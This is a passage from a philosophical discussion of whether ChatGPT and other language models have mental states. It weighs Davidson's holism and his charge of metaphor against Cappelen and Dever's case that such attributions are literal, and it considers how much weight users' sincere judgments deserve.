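They also have more in common with Davidson than their conclusion suggests. He too thinks that mental states come in large groups. He uses this to argue that a computer can't have one mental state if it lacks the many others that go with it, while they infer the others from the presence of one. If he accepted that ChatGPT had understood a single question, he would have to accept that it had most of the other mental states too.

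Davidson would probably object to the observation that they start from. In 1990 he called it metaphorical to say that computers play chess, and he could say the same about ChatGPT's understanding a question. Cappelen and Dever reply that such talk is neither metaphorical nor loose, and they consider, as one kind of evidence, whether people take it back. Someone who says that it is three o'clock will admit to speaking loosely when told that it is two minutes to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect a woman who reads a sentence in an ant's trail to admit, if pressed, that the trail has no meaning. Many ChatGPT users would make no such admission about its answers.

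Users who say that a language model thinks may be sincere, but they can still be wrong, like someone who sincerely says that a missile has a desire. How much weight we should give a user's opinion depends on what she has been able to observe. A traveller who has exchanged a few messages with a text-only model has much less evidence than one whose assistant has spent a year booking her flights, getting some connections wrong and learning which airports she dislikes.
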